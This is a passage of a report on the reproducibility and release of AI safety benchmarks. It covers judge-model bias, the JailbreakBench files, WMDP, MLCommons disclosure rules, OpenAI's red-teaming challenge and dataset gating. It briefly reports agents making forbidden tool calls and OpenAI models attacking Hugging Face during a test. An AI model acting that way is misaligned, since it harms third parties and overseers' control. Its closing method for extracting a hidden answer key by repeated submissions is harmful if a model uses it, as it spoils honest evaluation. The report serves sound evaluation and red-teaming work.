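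Automated measures of code quality, such as the score from the error-checking program Pylint, had no significant correlation with citations. Citation density did have a significant correlation, of 0.71, with the h-index of a paper's best-known author, a measure of how many well-cited papers that person has written. Prominent authors may write better papers, but their prominence had no significant correlation with code quality either. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, since people cite benchmarks they have never run.

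Peer review doesn't ensure that a benchmark is reproducible. Chu and colleagues argue that reviewers don't assess the code, and many benchmarks are never reviewed. Solanke reports that 36% circulate only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers often use to test jailbreaks, has more than 2,600 citations.

The study was small, and its testers ran example scripts without trying to reproduce the papers' results. The 39% is therefore an upper limit on the share of papers whose results another team could have obtained without changing the code. The testers also didn't run the comparison papers' code, so the study can't show whether safety benchmarks are harder to run than other research software. On the automated measures, benchmarks scored slightly higher on Pylint than the comparison code and were updated more often. The study leaves out agents and tests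 of hazardous knowledge. Its newest papers date from 2024, and later releases may be better or worse, although the share of runnable benchmarks did not change significantly within the study period.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks, including safety tests such as TruthfulQA and MLCommons AI Safety v0.5, against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, and another four had a script for only some of those results. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, so a second team could not have known how close its result had to be to the published one.

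These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Solanke's catalogue is newer, but it counts "stale" repositories without defining the term and doesn't test whether any benchmark's code runs. It lists 57 benchmarks from 2023, more than from any other year. The dependencies of their code could have changed in the three years since.

### Containers, live websites and missing runs

Agent benchmarks are harder to reproduce because the agent needs somewhere to act, such as a computer with files and programs or a set of websites. Authors often supply this environment as a container, but a container that works for its author may not work for anyone else. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent builds software-engineering benchmarks and the agent's setup scripts are then rerun in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 cases, a step that had worked in the agent's own container failed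 in the fresh one, usually because the step needed something the agent had installed or left behind.

People can make the same mistake on a laptop they have used for years, so every release should include a clean run. Even after a clean run, the scripts may check the wrong thing, and the software packages they download may later change or disappear. Saving a snapshot of the whole container protects against the package problem.

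Live websites can't go into a container. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding from the WebCanvas project that 12% of a sample of web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark had expired within a year. An expired task could make an agent look safer, because the agent can't leak data through a page that no longer loads. WebArena avoids the problem by running its 812 tasks on hosted copies of four web applications. These pages stay the same, but they are less like the sites agents encounter in real use. A safety benchmark could use hosted pages for the main score and a small, dated set of live tasks to check whether the results hold on live sites.

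Moving a benchmark to new software can introduce errors. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format. To check the conversions, they ran the same agent and model several times on the original and converted versions, then compared the averages and their standard errors. They also ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two harnesses. The spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses, so most large differences probably come from the models. Changing the harness could still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

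A result can also be reproducible and wrong. Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. The converted versions of four GAIA2 tasks never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out. Any team that used those versions would have got the same failures.

Published scores often don't show how many runs timed out or crashed. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing how many, and some counted them as wrong answers.

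How a team counts crashed requests could affect the harmful rate on Refusal-500 more than which model it tests. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers and 20 of the 500 requests crash. The harmful rate is 2.1% (10/480) if the team drops the crashes, 2.0% if it counts them as refusals, and 6.0% if it counts them as harmful. A reader who has only the percentage can't tell which rule the team used.

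Masters and colleagues took saved outputs from existing benchmarks and changed only the rule for scoring them. Scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places when the grader changed. Those models are old, but the problem is in the grading and could affect new models equally.

### A judge that counts 19 instead of 10

A new judge model can change a score even when the answers stay the same. Suppose people read all 500 of Model B's answers and find 10 harmful ones. The original judge is no longer available, so a second team grades the saved answers with a different judge. This judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches nine of the ten harmful answers. Its specificity, the share of harmless answers it correctly passes, is about 98% (480 of 490).

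| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| People say harmless | 10 | 480 | 490 |
| Total | 19 | 481 | 500 |

The second team reports 19 harmful answers, or 3.8%, nearly twice the human figure of 2.0%. More than half of the answers it calls harmful are harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a rate based on an imperfect judge's raw verdicts is generally biased in this way. With θ as the true harmful rate, the expected rate is:

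judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Here that is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.0204, or 0.038. The second term is larger because nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The same judge would barely change the score of a less safe model. If human graders find 70 harmful answers in 500, the judge catches 63 of them and wrongly flags about nine others, for a total of 72. The human graders find seven times as many harmful answers from this model as from Model B, but with the judge's totals of 72 and 19, the ratio is less than four. A judge like this one therefore understates the progress of the safest models.

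The formula also works in reverse:

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second team, this gives (0.038 − 0.0204) / 0.8796, or 2.0%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the team estimated the specificity at 99%, the same 19 verdicts would give a corrected rate of 3.1%, or about 16 harmful answers.

Small hand checks can't determine specificity that precisely. In the group's check of 200 answers, the original judge wrongly flagged one of 168 refusals, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.1% to 3.3% for that error rate. Among 490 harmless answers, that would be between almost no false alarms and about 16. For a model as safe as Model B, it would be more useful for people to read every answer the judge flags, since there are only 19 and reading them would remove all the false alarms. A random sample of the other 481 could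 then give a rough idea of how many harmful answers the judge misses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a score is raw or corrected and giving the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. The report should also give the size of the hand check and whether it covered each model separately. A judge may misread one model's style more often than another's, so a shared correction can favour one of them. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

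### Comparing verdicts item by item

The second team may want to know whether the difference between 10 and 19 could be due to chance. If it has only the totals, it has to treat them as two independent samples of 500 answers. The difference is 1.8 percentage points with a standard error of 1.06 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. At the usual 5% threshold, the team would conclude that the two ways of grading don't clearly differ.

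But the samples aren't independent, because the people and the judge graded the same 500 answers. McNemar's exact test uses this fact by ignoring all the answers on which they agreed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which applies the test to a Yiddish language model, explains that under the null hypothesis each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In this case, there are 11 disagreements. The judge was stricter in ten and the human graders in one. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

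p = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ = 24/2048 ≈ 0.012

The judge is therefore probably stricter than people, so the second team should not report its 19 as a change in the model. The team could conclude this only because it had both verdicts on every answer.

Totals can hide much worse problems. A useless judge might miss all ten harmful answers and flag 19 harmless ones, for the same total of 19 as the judge above. The item-by-item comparison would show 19 disagreements in one direction and 10 in the other, with a p-value of about 0.14. The table of disagreements is more informative here than the p-value, because it shows that the judge and the human graders never flagged the same answer.

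*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* gives an example of totals that look alike. Two kinds of objection changed one model's answers at rates less than one percentage point apart, but the paired comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.30. For every ten questions on which one kind of objection worked and the other failed, there were about three on which the reverse happened.

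Researchers can share item-level results cheaply. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) comes with the raw scores of all 19 models on every item, so readers can recompute each figure without a graphics processor. For Refusal-500, the file could start like this:

```text
item,model,attempt,status,judge_verdict,human_verdict
118,model-b-2026-08-03,1,answered,harmful,harmless
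119,model-b-2026-08-03,1,answered,harmless,harmless
120,model-b-2026-08-03,1,timed_out,,
```

A reader can use this file to compare two models on the same requests, count the crashes under a different rule, or remove the 12 mislabelled requests. The file isn't enough to check whether a verdict is right, because that requires reading the model's answer.

Other researchers can also use saved answers and actions to find things that the original team never looked for. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely. In 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, the agent had made a forbidden tool call. They found this without running a model, but they needed records of each agent's actions as well as the verdicts.

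### Whether reproducibility requires full openness

Reuel and colleagues draw on benchmarking in other fields to argue that a benchmark's data and scripts must be available for its results to be reproducible. If these are public, anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test without asking for permission or trusting the owner's choice of inspector. Many users are also more likely than one inspector to find a rare fault. Another team found the empty Pythia answers in the HELM records because it could compare the results item by item.

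A benchmark result can be reproduced without giving every team access to the test. A government institute or an independent laboratory could receive the items, harness and model outputs under an agreement, rerun the test and publish its findings. STREAM accepts a similar arrangement when a report on chemical or biological tests leaves out dangerous details. This would keep a hazardous answer key from the public and make it harder for developers to train on the items.

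The value of a trusted rerun depends on what the third party can see. If it can only start the owner's program, it will reproduce the owner's mistakes, as with the four GAIA2 tasks that always timed out. Reviewers who can read the tasks and the agents' actions have a chance of finding such faults, as Shi and colleagues did. One reviewer may miss faults that another would notice, so an important closed test should have at least two, working separately. Neither *BetterBench* nor *Benchmark of Benchmarks* can show how well this works, since both examined only public benchmarks.

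Full openness is the easiest way to make a result reproducible, but it isn't strictly necessary. Someone independent needs full access to the benchmark, and readers need enough information to judge that person's work. An owner who publishes only the score from a private test doesn't meet either requirement.

Replication needs even less access to the original files. The owner of a closed test can usually publish the harm policy, the threat model and the scoring rule, and a second team can work from these to write its own 500 requests. If the new requests lead to the same conclusion about Model B, that is also evidence that the original set wasn't unusually easy or badly labelled.

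Owners can also publish parts of the results. Masters and colleagues propose rollout cards, which are records of an agent's runs published with the rules behind each score. When privacy, licensing or another restriction prevents full publication, the card lists the missing fields, gives the reason and states whether the remaining record is redacted, gated or only a summary. The owners of a closed version of Refusal-500 could keep the file of item numbers and verdicts public. Readers could then repeat the McNemar test without seeing the requests, and the inspectors could check the verdicts against the answers.

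## Attack material: what a published benchmark can give a misuser

Other teams need to read the 70 harmful answers behind the 86% score on Refusal-500 to check the judge's verdicts, but someone who wants to cause harm may want to read them too. Whether the group should publish them depends on how much more they would help that person than a search engine and an ordinary chatbot would.

### From plain requests to working exploits

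This table ranks the contents of a release by the uplift they could give, from least to most.

| Material | What a misuser could gain | What makes it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Usually very little | A request names a material, target or method that few people know about |
| Working jailbreaks | A way past a model's safeguards to whatever the model knows | The jailbreak works on many models, including strong ones |
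| Harmful model outputs | Ready-made text or instructions, which may be wrong | A specialist has confirmed that the answer is right |
| Hazardous answer keys and rubrics | Facts that an expert has checked, or a list of the details that matter | The expert drew on knowledge that nobody had published |
| Working exploits | A program that breaks into software | Many people still run the vulnerable version |

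This order is a judgement, since nobody has measured it, and it can change with the subject. For example, a hundred harmful answers about defamation are less dangerous than one good jailbreak for a model that can give detailed information about weapons.

A list of harmful questions is of little use to a misuser without the answers. If the release also includes harmful answers, someone could train an open-weight model on the pairs to make it more compliant with harmful requests. The card for Refusal-500 prohibits that use for this reason, although the prohibition won't stop a determined person.

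A misuser can learn much more from an answer key, even when every fact in it is already on the web. A beginner who looks up a difficult procedure may find conflicting accounts and have no way to tell which is right, but the key gives the answer an expert judged correct.

A grading rubric can be just as revealing. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tests whether AI systems give away dangerous biomedical details, using 480 prompts built from 24 scenarios. For each scenario, it defines five critical details that would make an answer more specific or more useful in practice. Graders need this list of 120 details, but a misuser can also use it to learn what to look for, and would get much less help from the prompts alone.

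BioDisclose also shows a good way to sort model outputs, using four levels: refusal, general discussion, partial answer with technical details, and complete workflow. The researchers collected 2,400 answers from five deployed AI systems. Based on their percentages, 57 were complete workflows and another 809 had technical details. They plan to withhold the complete workflows, redact the detailed answers where necessary, and share the rest after routine screening. Outsiders therefore won't see 2.4% of the answers at all, but they can still get the label for every answer.

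A program assigns the levels by looking for signs such as quantities and ordered steps. In a check of 250 answers, it missed about 9% of those that people had placed in the top two levels. If nobody read the answers before release, some detailed ones would be released labelled as general discussion. Zhu and colleagues didn't establish whether the instructions would work, so the levels measure how much a system disclosed, not how much that would help anyone.

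Working exploits come last in the table because people can use them without understanding them. A cybersecurity benchmark may include one to prove that a task can be solved. An exploit for a puzzle written for the test is useless anywhere else. If the exploit targets a real product, the risk depends on how many of the product's users have installed the patch.

### WMDP and questions about neighbouring knowledge

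The makers of a knowledge test can't simply leave out the answers, so Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan, Anjali Gopal and colleagues (2024) limited what the questions ask. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that someone would need to work towards a weapon, or closely related knowledge, but avoid the dangerous steps themselves.

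Before release, specialists also removed questions containing sensitive information, and the makers took US export controls into account. They could then publish the remaining questions with their answers.

A low score on a proxy test is fairly reassuring, since a model that doesn't know the basics probably doesn't know the hard parts either. A high score is harder to interpret because a model could, like many biologists, do well on the biology questions without knowing how to make a weapon.

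Li and colleagues also wanted WMDP to test unlearning, which is training that tries to remove a subject from a model. Because the 3,668 questions are a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, a developer could remove the knowledge they cover and still leave some of the related, more dangerous knowledge in the model.

Another limit of multiple-choice questions is that a correct answer shows that a model recognises a fact, but not how much detail it would give someone who asked for help. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote open-ended prompts for BioDisclose, which measure this more directly, and as a result they have to withhold much more of their material.

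### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping attack material private rests on four claims:

1. The material works.
2. It is hard to find elsewhere.
3. People who might misuse it would find it and use it.
4. Withholding it costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

The uplift is roughly the product of the first three, so if any of them is close to zero, the uplift is too, and even a small burden on defenders is then unjustified.

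A published file of "successful" attacks may contain many useless ones, because benchmarks can overcount successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by StrongREJECT's developers that yes-or-no verdicts overestimate jailbreaks, because a model can avoid refusing and still say nothing useful. The paper also reports that its own judge models tended to call safe answers unsafe. But a benchmark's developers often can't tell which attacks are useless, and they can hardly try out a dangerous procedure to see. It makes sense to assume that the attacks work when they concern weapons, but much less sense when they concern defamation.

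Attack material is often not hard to find, because many attacks are already public. The MLCommons benchmark uses twelve attacks, all from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a patient person could assemble a similar collection. A benchmark's results can save a misuser effort by showing which attacks still work and on which models.

The wastewater engineer's benchmark on Kaggle was valuable because its expert-written material existed nowhere else on the web. In a test of hazardous knowledge, the same originality would make the answer key more dangerous, so "write something new" isn't good advice for every kind of benchmark.

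The claim that misusers would find and use the files is the least certain of the four. A skilled attacker may not need them, and an unskilled one is unlikely to browse research repositories. That leaves people with some training and a gap in their knowledge, roughly the attacker Zhu and colleagues assume. Nobody knows how many such people there are. They may not need to visit the repository themselves, since an AI system with web search could find the file for them, and a model trained on a copy might repeat parts of it.

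The claim about costs faces two serious objections. First, a company that trains a filter needs thousands of examples of harmful requests and answers, while an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Second, secrecy could hurt the weakest defenders most, because large developers can produce their own examples or share them privately, but a small company that runs an open-weight model may have only what is public.

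Secrecy also hides weak tests, as the MLCommons results show. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or may have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, or that the judge may have made errors. An outsider would want to read the altered prompts and the answers to decide between these explanations, but they aren't public.

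The argument for withholding is persuasive for expert answer keys, complete high-severity outputs and exploits for software that people still use. It is weak for plain requests and old jailbreaks already in circulation. Most releases contain both kinds of file, so a single decision for the whole repository will usually be wrong for some of them.

### The JailbreakBench files

JailbreakBench tests whether jailbreaks get models to comply with harmful requests, and its makers published the attacks and the models' responses along with the test. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses in the repository, from four models under five attack methods. Of these, 940 (52%) are labelled as successful jailbreaks. The successful responses include defamatory articles, phishing instructions and scripts for manipulating people, all in plain text.

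The repository had no warning or access control, and its MIT licence lets people use the contents for almost any purpose. Chu and colleagues call repositories like this "unguarded attack resources". They report that 68 people had starred this one and eight had made public copies, while the main JailbreakBench repository had 366 stars and 59 copies. They suspect that many more people have seen the harmful content. That is likely, but it wouldn't show that anyone had misused it. Chu and colleagues didn't check whether any of the 940 answers was accurate or better than the results of a web search.

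Patrick Chao, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who made JailbreakBench, considered the risk in their paper and defended publication. They argued that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could already attack undefended models. They also argued that a search engine can find most of what a jailbreak gets out of a model, because models learn from the web, and that researchers can use the attacks to find weaknesses and train safer models. The team shared its files with leading AI companies before the release.

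Reproducibility was another reason to publish attack prompts. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench requires researchers who submit results to release their prompts. Without them, a second team would have to generate its own, and any difference in scores could be due to the different prompts.

These files probably give a misuser little help. The models were Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. A stored phishing message is at best a template, and anyone who wants one can get a better message from a current open-weight model, with the victim's name and employer already in it. Some of the attacks may still work on the two open-weight models, whose released weights don't change, but a misuser has little reason to use models that old.

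However, the argument that a search engine would do just as well is getting weaker. It was reasonable for GPT-4's account of a phishing scam, but a stronger model can combine scattered sources, correct their errors and adapt the result to a person's equipment, which no single web page can do. A group that repeated the JailbreakBench release today with frontier models and biological requests couldn't rely on that argument as it stood in 2024.

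However much uplift the benchmark gives a misuser, leaving out the warning was a mistake, because a warning takes one paragraph and doesn't make the benchmark less useful to honest users. It wouldn't deter a criminal, but a student who clones the repository would know what is in it, and a developer who collects training data would know that these answers need separate handling. Someone who finds the files through a search may never open the paper.

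### MLCommons' test for disclosure

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 withholds much of what JailbreakBench published. It starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, and sends them to eight open-weight models. It then applies the jailbreaks to the same requests and compares the results. The main score is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack

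The average safe-response rate fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, though three models are too few to conclude much about the effect of size.

Maple and colleagues propose that before publishing a weakness, authors weigh how bad the harm could be (severity), whether the weakness appears in more than one model (transferability), whether the attack is easy to repeat many times (scalability), and whether the developer can repair the weakness (patchability). They would also ask whether the information only documents the weakness or reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

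Suppose the Refusal-500 group finds a jailbreak that works on one commercial chatbot and produces insulting jokes. The harm is mild, the attack doesn't transfer to other models, and the developer can fix it, so the group can report it, wait and then publish. A jailbreak that gets weapons advice from several open-weight models is a much harder case. The developers can improve their next models, but they can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

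Waiting therefore doesn't help with open-weight models. The group can keep the jailbreak private indefinitely or publish it knowing it will keep working. The argument for secrecy looks strongest here, but a misuser with the model's files may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* warns that determined attackers could fine-tune such models to bypass their refusals.

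How much a published jailbreak adds to the risk of misuse therefore depends on who is likely to use it. It helps little if that person can fine-tune a model or find one that somebody else has altered, and more if they can only type into a chat window. Companies that run these models also have reason to want the details, because they have to build their own filters. The four properties help authors see this conflict, but there is no rule for how much each should count, so two careful groups could apply them to the same jailbreak and reach different decisions.

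In its own release, MLCommons published the method, the classification of attacks, the grading rubric and the judge's error rates, along with each model's overall grade and resilience gap. It withheld the attack prompts, the code, the names of the attacks within each category and the details of its judge models. Authorised reviewers can see the evidence under controlled conditions, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack code so far. A second reason for withholding this material was to prevent developers from training on the test.

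Because nobody can recall published results, MLCommons treated each decision as permanent and considered the worst realistic harm. For each hazard, it asked about severity, scale and reversibility, and whether the content had any lawful purpose. It also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether they lacked information or physical resources. The last question matters a great deal because a written answer helps an attacker less if the main obstacle is getting hold of a rare material.

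Two categories received the closest scrutiny. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, it plans to publish results for individual models in future, because child-safety experts said these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. A score that identifies a weak model is much less useful to an offender than the prompt that exposed the weakness.

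Version 1.0 has no hazard-level results for individual models, mainly because they would be too inaccurate. MLCommons decided that results this sensitive need margins of error, and it couldn't yet calculate margins that included the judge's mistakes. The samples are also small. If a model gave unsafe answers to 12 of the 24 plain requests in a category, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 31% to 69%, even without counting the judge's mistakes. Publishing such a figure could lead misusers to a model, or buyers away from it, because of a chance result.

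### OpenAI's red-teaming challenge on Kaggle

OpenAI had taken a far more open approach in August 2025, when it announced two open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). On the same day, it invited the public to find unknown problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, through a Kaggle competition with $500,000 in prizes. The company explained that subtle or deeply hidden flaws call for thousands of independent minds, and that every new issue can become a reusable test (quoted in Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*).

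According to a participant's copy of the rules (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*), each team could submit up to five findings as structured JSON files containing the prompts, the model's outputs and the means to reproduce them. Each team also had to write a public-style report, called a Kaggle Writeup, on its strategy, tools, threat analysis and lessons. Open-source software and a notebook that reproduced the findings were optional. Teams could use any method that left the model's weights unchanged.

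The judges gave each finding up to ten points for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. Full marks for reproducibility required a program that automatically demonstrated the problem across variations. A perfect entry would have described a new kind of catastrophic failure that could affect billions of people and included software to produce it on demand. MLCommons would treat nearly all of these properties as reasons not to publish.

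The competition's topics reduced this risk. OpenAI asked for cases of deception, cheating on tasks, sabotage, hidden goals and similar misbehaviour by the model itself. Someone who wants to harm others gains little from learning that a model lies about finishing a task. Weedon noted that the challenge did not emphasise familiar harms such as child sexual abuse material and misinformation. She saw this as a gap in OpenAI's priorities, but it also kept some of the worst material out of the competition.

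MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that Shuo Chen's team reached the top 20 with work on subverting safety guardrails that depend on a model's reasoning. MCML, a German centre for machine learning, presents the work as a guide to building stronger safeguards, but an attacker could use it as a guide to defeating safeguards.

Another safety test suggests a limit to the damage such findings could do. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss models before release to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered models did worse than OpenAI's o3, and only slightly better than other open-weight models on biology. A jailbreak gives access to capabilities a model already has, so in these two subjects it would probably unlock less than OpenAI's training did. Few benchmark authors can afford such a test, but it provides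 the right kind of evidence because it compares the release with what misusers already have.

Entrants had to keep each finding in a private Kaggle dataset until the deadline on 26 August, three weeks after the launch. The judges used the files' timestamps to decide who found a problem first. This kept the competition fair, but it wasn't the delay security researchers normally allow for repairs. OpenAI could not have repaired the downloaded copies in any case.

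The competition produced public material. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and one of the ten winners of $50,000, links to its submission on Kaggle. The total number of submissions is unclear. The copy of the rules lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, while MCML counts more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, perhaps because the copy was made before the last entries came in.

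OpenAI had also promised to turn the validated findings into an open evaluation dataset. More than a year after the deadline, there is no clear public record of that dataset. OpenAI may have used the findings internally, but outside defenders have had to use separate writeups of uneven quality. An attacker needs only one good writeup. The dataset was the part of the release most worth finishing, because checked and documented findings would have helped defenders more.

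OpenAI was more cautious with biology. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (September 2025) invited experienced researchers to apply to search for one jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The potential harm was more severe, and OpenAI can respond to what researchers find because GPT-5 runs on its servers. Under the MLCommons test, both facts favour keeping the results private at first.

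### Whether anyone has measured harm

There is no known measured case of harm from a published safety benchmark. Chu and colleagues counted harmful files, stars and copies, but traced none of them to a crime or an injury. BioDisclose measured what AI systems disclosed, and the MLCommons benchmark measured how often safeguards failed. Neither was designed to measure what a misuser gained from a benchmark's files.

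An incident in July 2026 comes closest. OpenAI found that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test on a benchmark of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the models' refusals. The harm came from running capable agents without adequate containment, and keeping the benchmark's files private would not by itself have prevented it.

The lack of a measured case of misuse is only weak evidence that published benchmarks are safe. Hosts don't know what people do with a file after they download it, and criminals have no reason to disclose which files they used. The benefits are just as poorly measured. Nobody has shown how many attacks failed because a defender had trained a filter on public jailbreaks, so both sides are relying on plausible reasoning.

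To measure uplift more directly, researchers could give two groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Both groups would have web search, but only one would also have a comparable set of benchmark files. If the group with the files did no better, that would be a good reason to publish similar material. The result would apply only to people with the same level of skill as the participants, and the stand-in might leave out whatever makes the real task difficult.

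The Refusal-500 group can't run a trial for every release, but it can check its 70 harmful answers. For each one, a specialist could spend 20 minutes looking for the same information on the web and asking an ordinary chatbot for it. That would take about 23 hours in total. The group could then publish the answers that add nothing and withhold any that are both correct and hard to find.

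## Access levels: open, gated, partly withheld and hosted tests

The Refusal-500 group can sort its 70 harmful answers into those that add nothing to what a web search would find and those that are both correct and hard to find. It then has to decide who may read each kind. It can choose an option between publishing to everyone and showing nobody, as several recent tests of dangerous biology and chemistry do.

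### Five levels of access

Anyone can download an open benchmark, usually without an account. With an automatic gate, people get the files as soon as they log in, share their contact details and accept terms. With a manual gate, the owner reads each request before granting or refusing access. A partial release makes some items public and withholds the rest. In a hosted test, outsiders get no items. They provide access to a model, and the benchmark's owner or a trusted evaluator runs the test and reports the score.

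| Level | Who can check a result | Who has no access | Cost to the owner | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Nobody | Almost none | Copies spread and nobody can recall them |
| Automatic gate | Anyone with an account | Web crawlers, and people who won't share an email address | A few minutes of setup | A false name and a throwaway address are enough to get in |
| Manual gate | People the owner approves | Anyone the owner rejects or never answers | Staff time for every request, for as long as people use the benchmark | An approved user leaks a copy, or the owner turns away honest critics |
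| Partial release | Anyone, for the public part; the owner and chosen inspectors, for the rest | The public, for the withheld items | Two sets of files to maintain | The public items are easier, or better made, than the withheld ones |
| Hosted test | The owner and any inspectors with full access | Everyone else | Computing, security and staff time for every model | The owner makes a mistake that nobody else can see |

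A hosted test can also leak. When the owner tests a commercial model through its API, the model's developer receives every item, so the two need an agreement on what the developer may store.

### How gating works on Hugging Face

Gating is off until the dataset's owner enables it in the repository's settings. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, a user must then log in, request access in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. Approval is automatic by default, so the user gets the files immediately and the owner may never look at their name. An owner who wants to review requests must turn on manual approval separately.

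If the owner chooses manual review, each request waits in a pending list until the owner accepts or rejects it. The owner can get emails about new requests daily or in real time, and can give access to people who haven't requested it. In either mode, the owner can ask for extra details on the form, such as the applicant's country or purpose, and download a report of everyone who has requested access. The owner can also block a user at any time without notice.

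Hugging Face gives early access to research data before a wider release as a common use of gating. A hazardous answer key needs much more protection than that, and some details of the system could catch its owner out:

- Each approval is for one person, so ten people in a laboratory need ten approvals. But if an organisation's account holds the dataset, the organisation's own members skip the gate unless the owner turns on another option. A group that uses its university's account could give the files to colleagues it has never met.
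- A gate covers a whole repository. Files that need different levels of access have to go in different repositories.
- The repository has to be public for the gate to work. If it is private, approved outsiders just get an error.
- Paying organisations can put several repositories behind one gate. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that a single approval then covers everything in the collection, including repositories added later. If the group had approved 300 people for Refusal-500 and then added a hazardous test to the same collection, all 300 could download it.

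### What a gate cannot do

A gate controls downloads from one page. Once someone has downloaded the files, the owner can block that person from downloading them again but can't delete the copy or stop the person from uploading it elsewhere under a new name. People who accept the terms of use only promise to follow them. The access report lists who asked for the files and when, but not who has them now.

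The owner cannot easily trace a leak, because every approved user gets identical files. The owner could send each user a version with a few harmless differences in wording, but would have to do so outside the Hub's gate, and the copies would no longer match the published checksum.

Adding a gate later doesn't restrict copies that people have already downloaded. If Refusal-500 were open for a month before the group gated it, anyone who downloaded it in that month would still have it. Deleting a hazardous item isn't enough either, because Git keeps the old revision, which approved users can still load.

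An automatic gate still keeps out crawlers that don't log in and shows every user the terms. It also gives the group a mailing list, which would have been useful when the lawyer found the 12 mislabelled requests. But users have to put an access token in any script that downloads the files, and anonymous reviewers have to identify themselves to the people whose work they are reviewing.

### Private datasets and hidden tests

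Kaggle also lets owners keep a dataset private. Kaggle's *Quarterly product update* (2018) announced that owners could share their projects with collaborators. This suits a project team or a few reviewers the owner has already vetted.

A Kaggle competition can hide its test data from thousands of entrants. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that Kaggle splits the test set in two, usually at random. Scores on the public part appear on the leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the final result. "Public" refers to the scores and doesn't mean that entrants can read the answers.

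Hidden data is harder for entrants to work with. Mai (2023), in *Hidden dataset*, asked the organisers of a machine unlearning competition how to test an algorithm without access to the data, and whether that meant submitting the notebook every time. One organiser agreed that the setup was "a little complicated" and recommended starter material. A hidden safety test should likewise come with a few harmless items in the same format, so that entrants can debug their code on their own machines.

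On Hugging Face, benchmark authors can build a similar system themselves. *How to Build a Benchmark with a Private Test Set* (2026), a community guide, describes its four parts: a public leaderboard, a private program that scores submissions, a dataset of submissions and a dataset of results. Users run their own models and submit the predictions, so they need the questions, and only the reference answers can stay private. To hide the questions as well, the benchmark authors have to run the models.

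A private answer key can still leak through the scores. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the leaderboard gives exact scores. A user submits a full set of guesses, then changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both are wrong, and one more submission shows which of the other two is right. The user needs at most 201 submissions to recover the whole key. With a limit of five submissions a week, this would take about 40 weeks, and rounding the scores would slow it down further.

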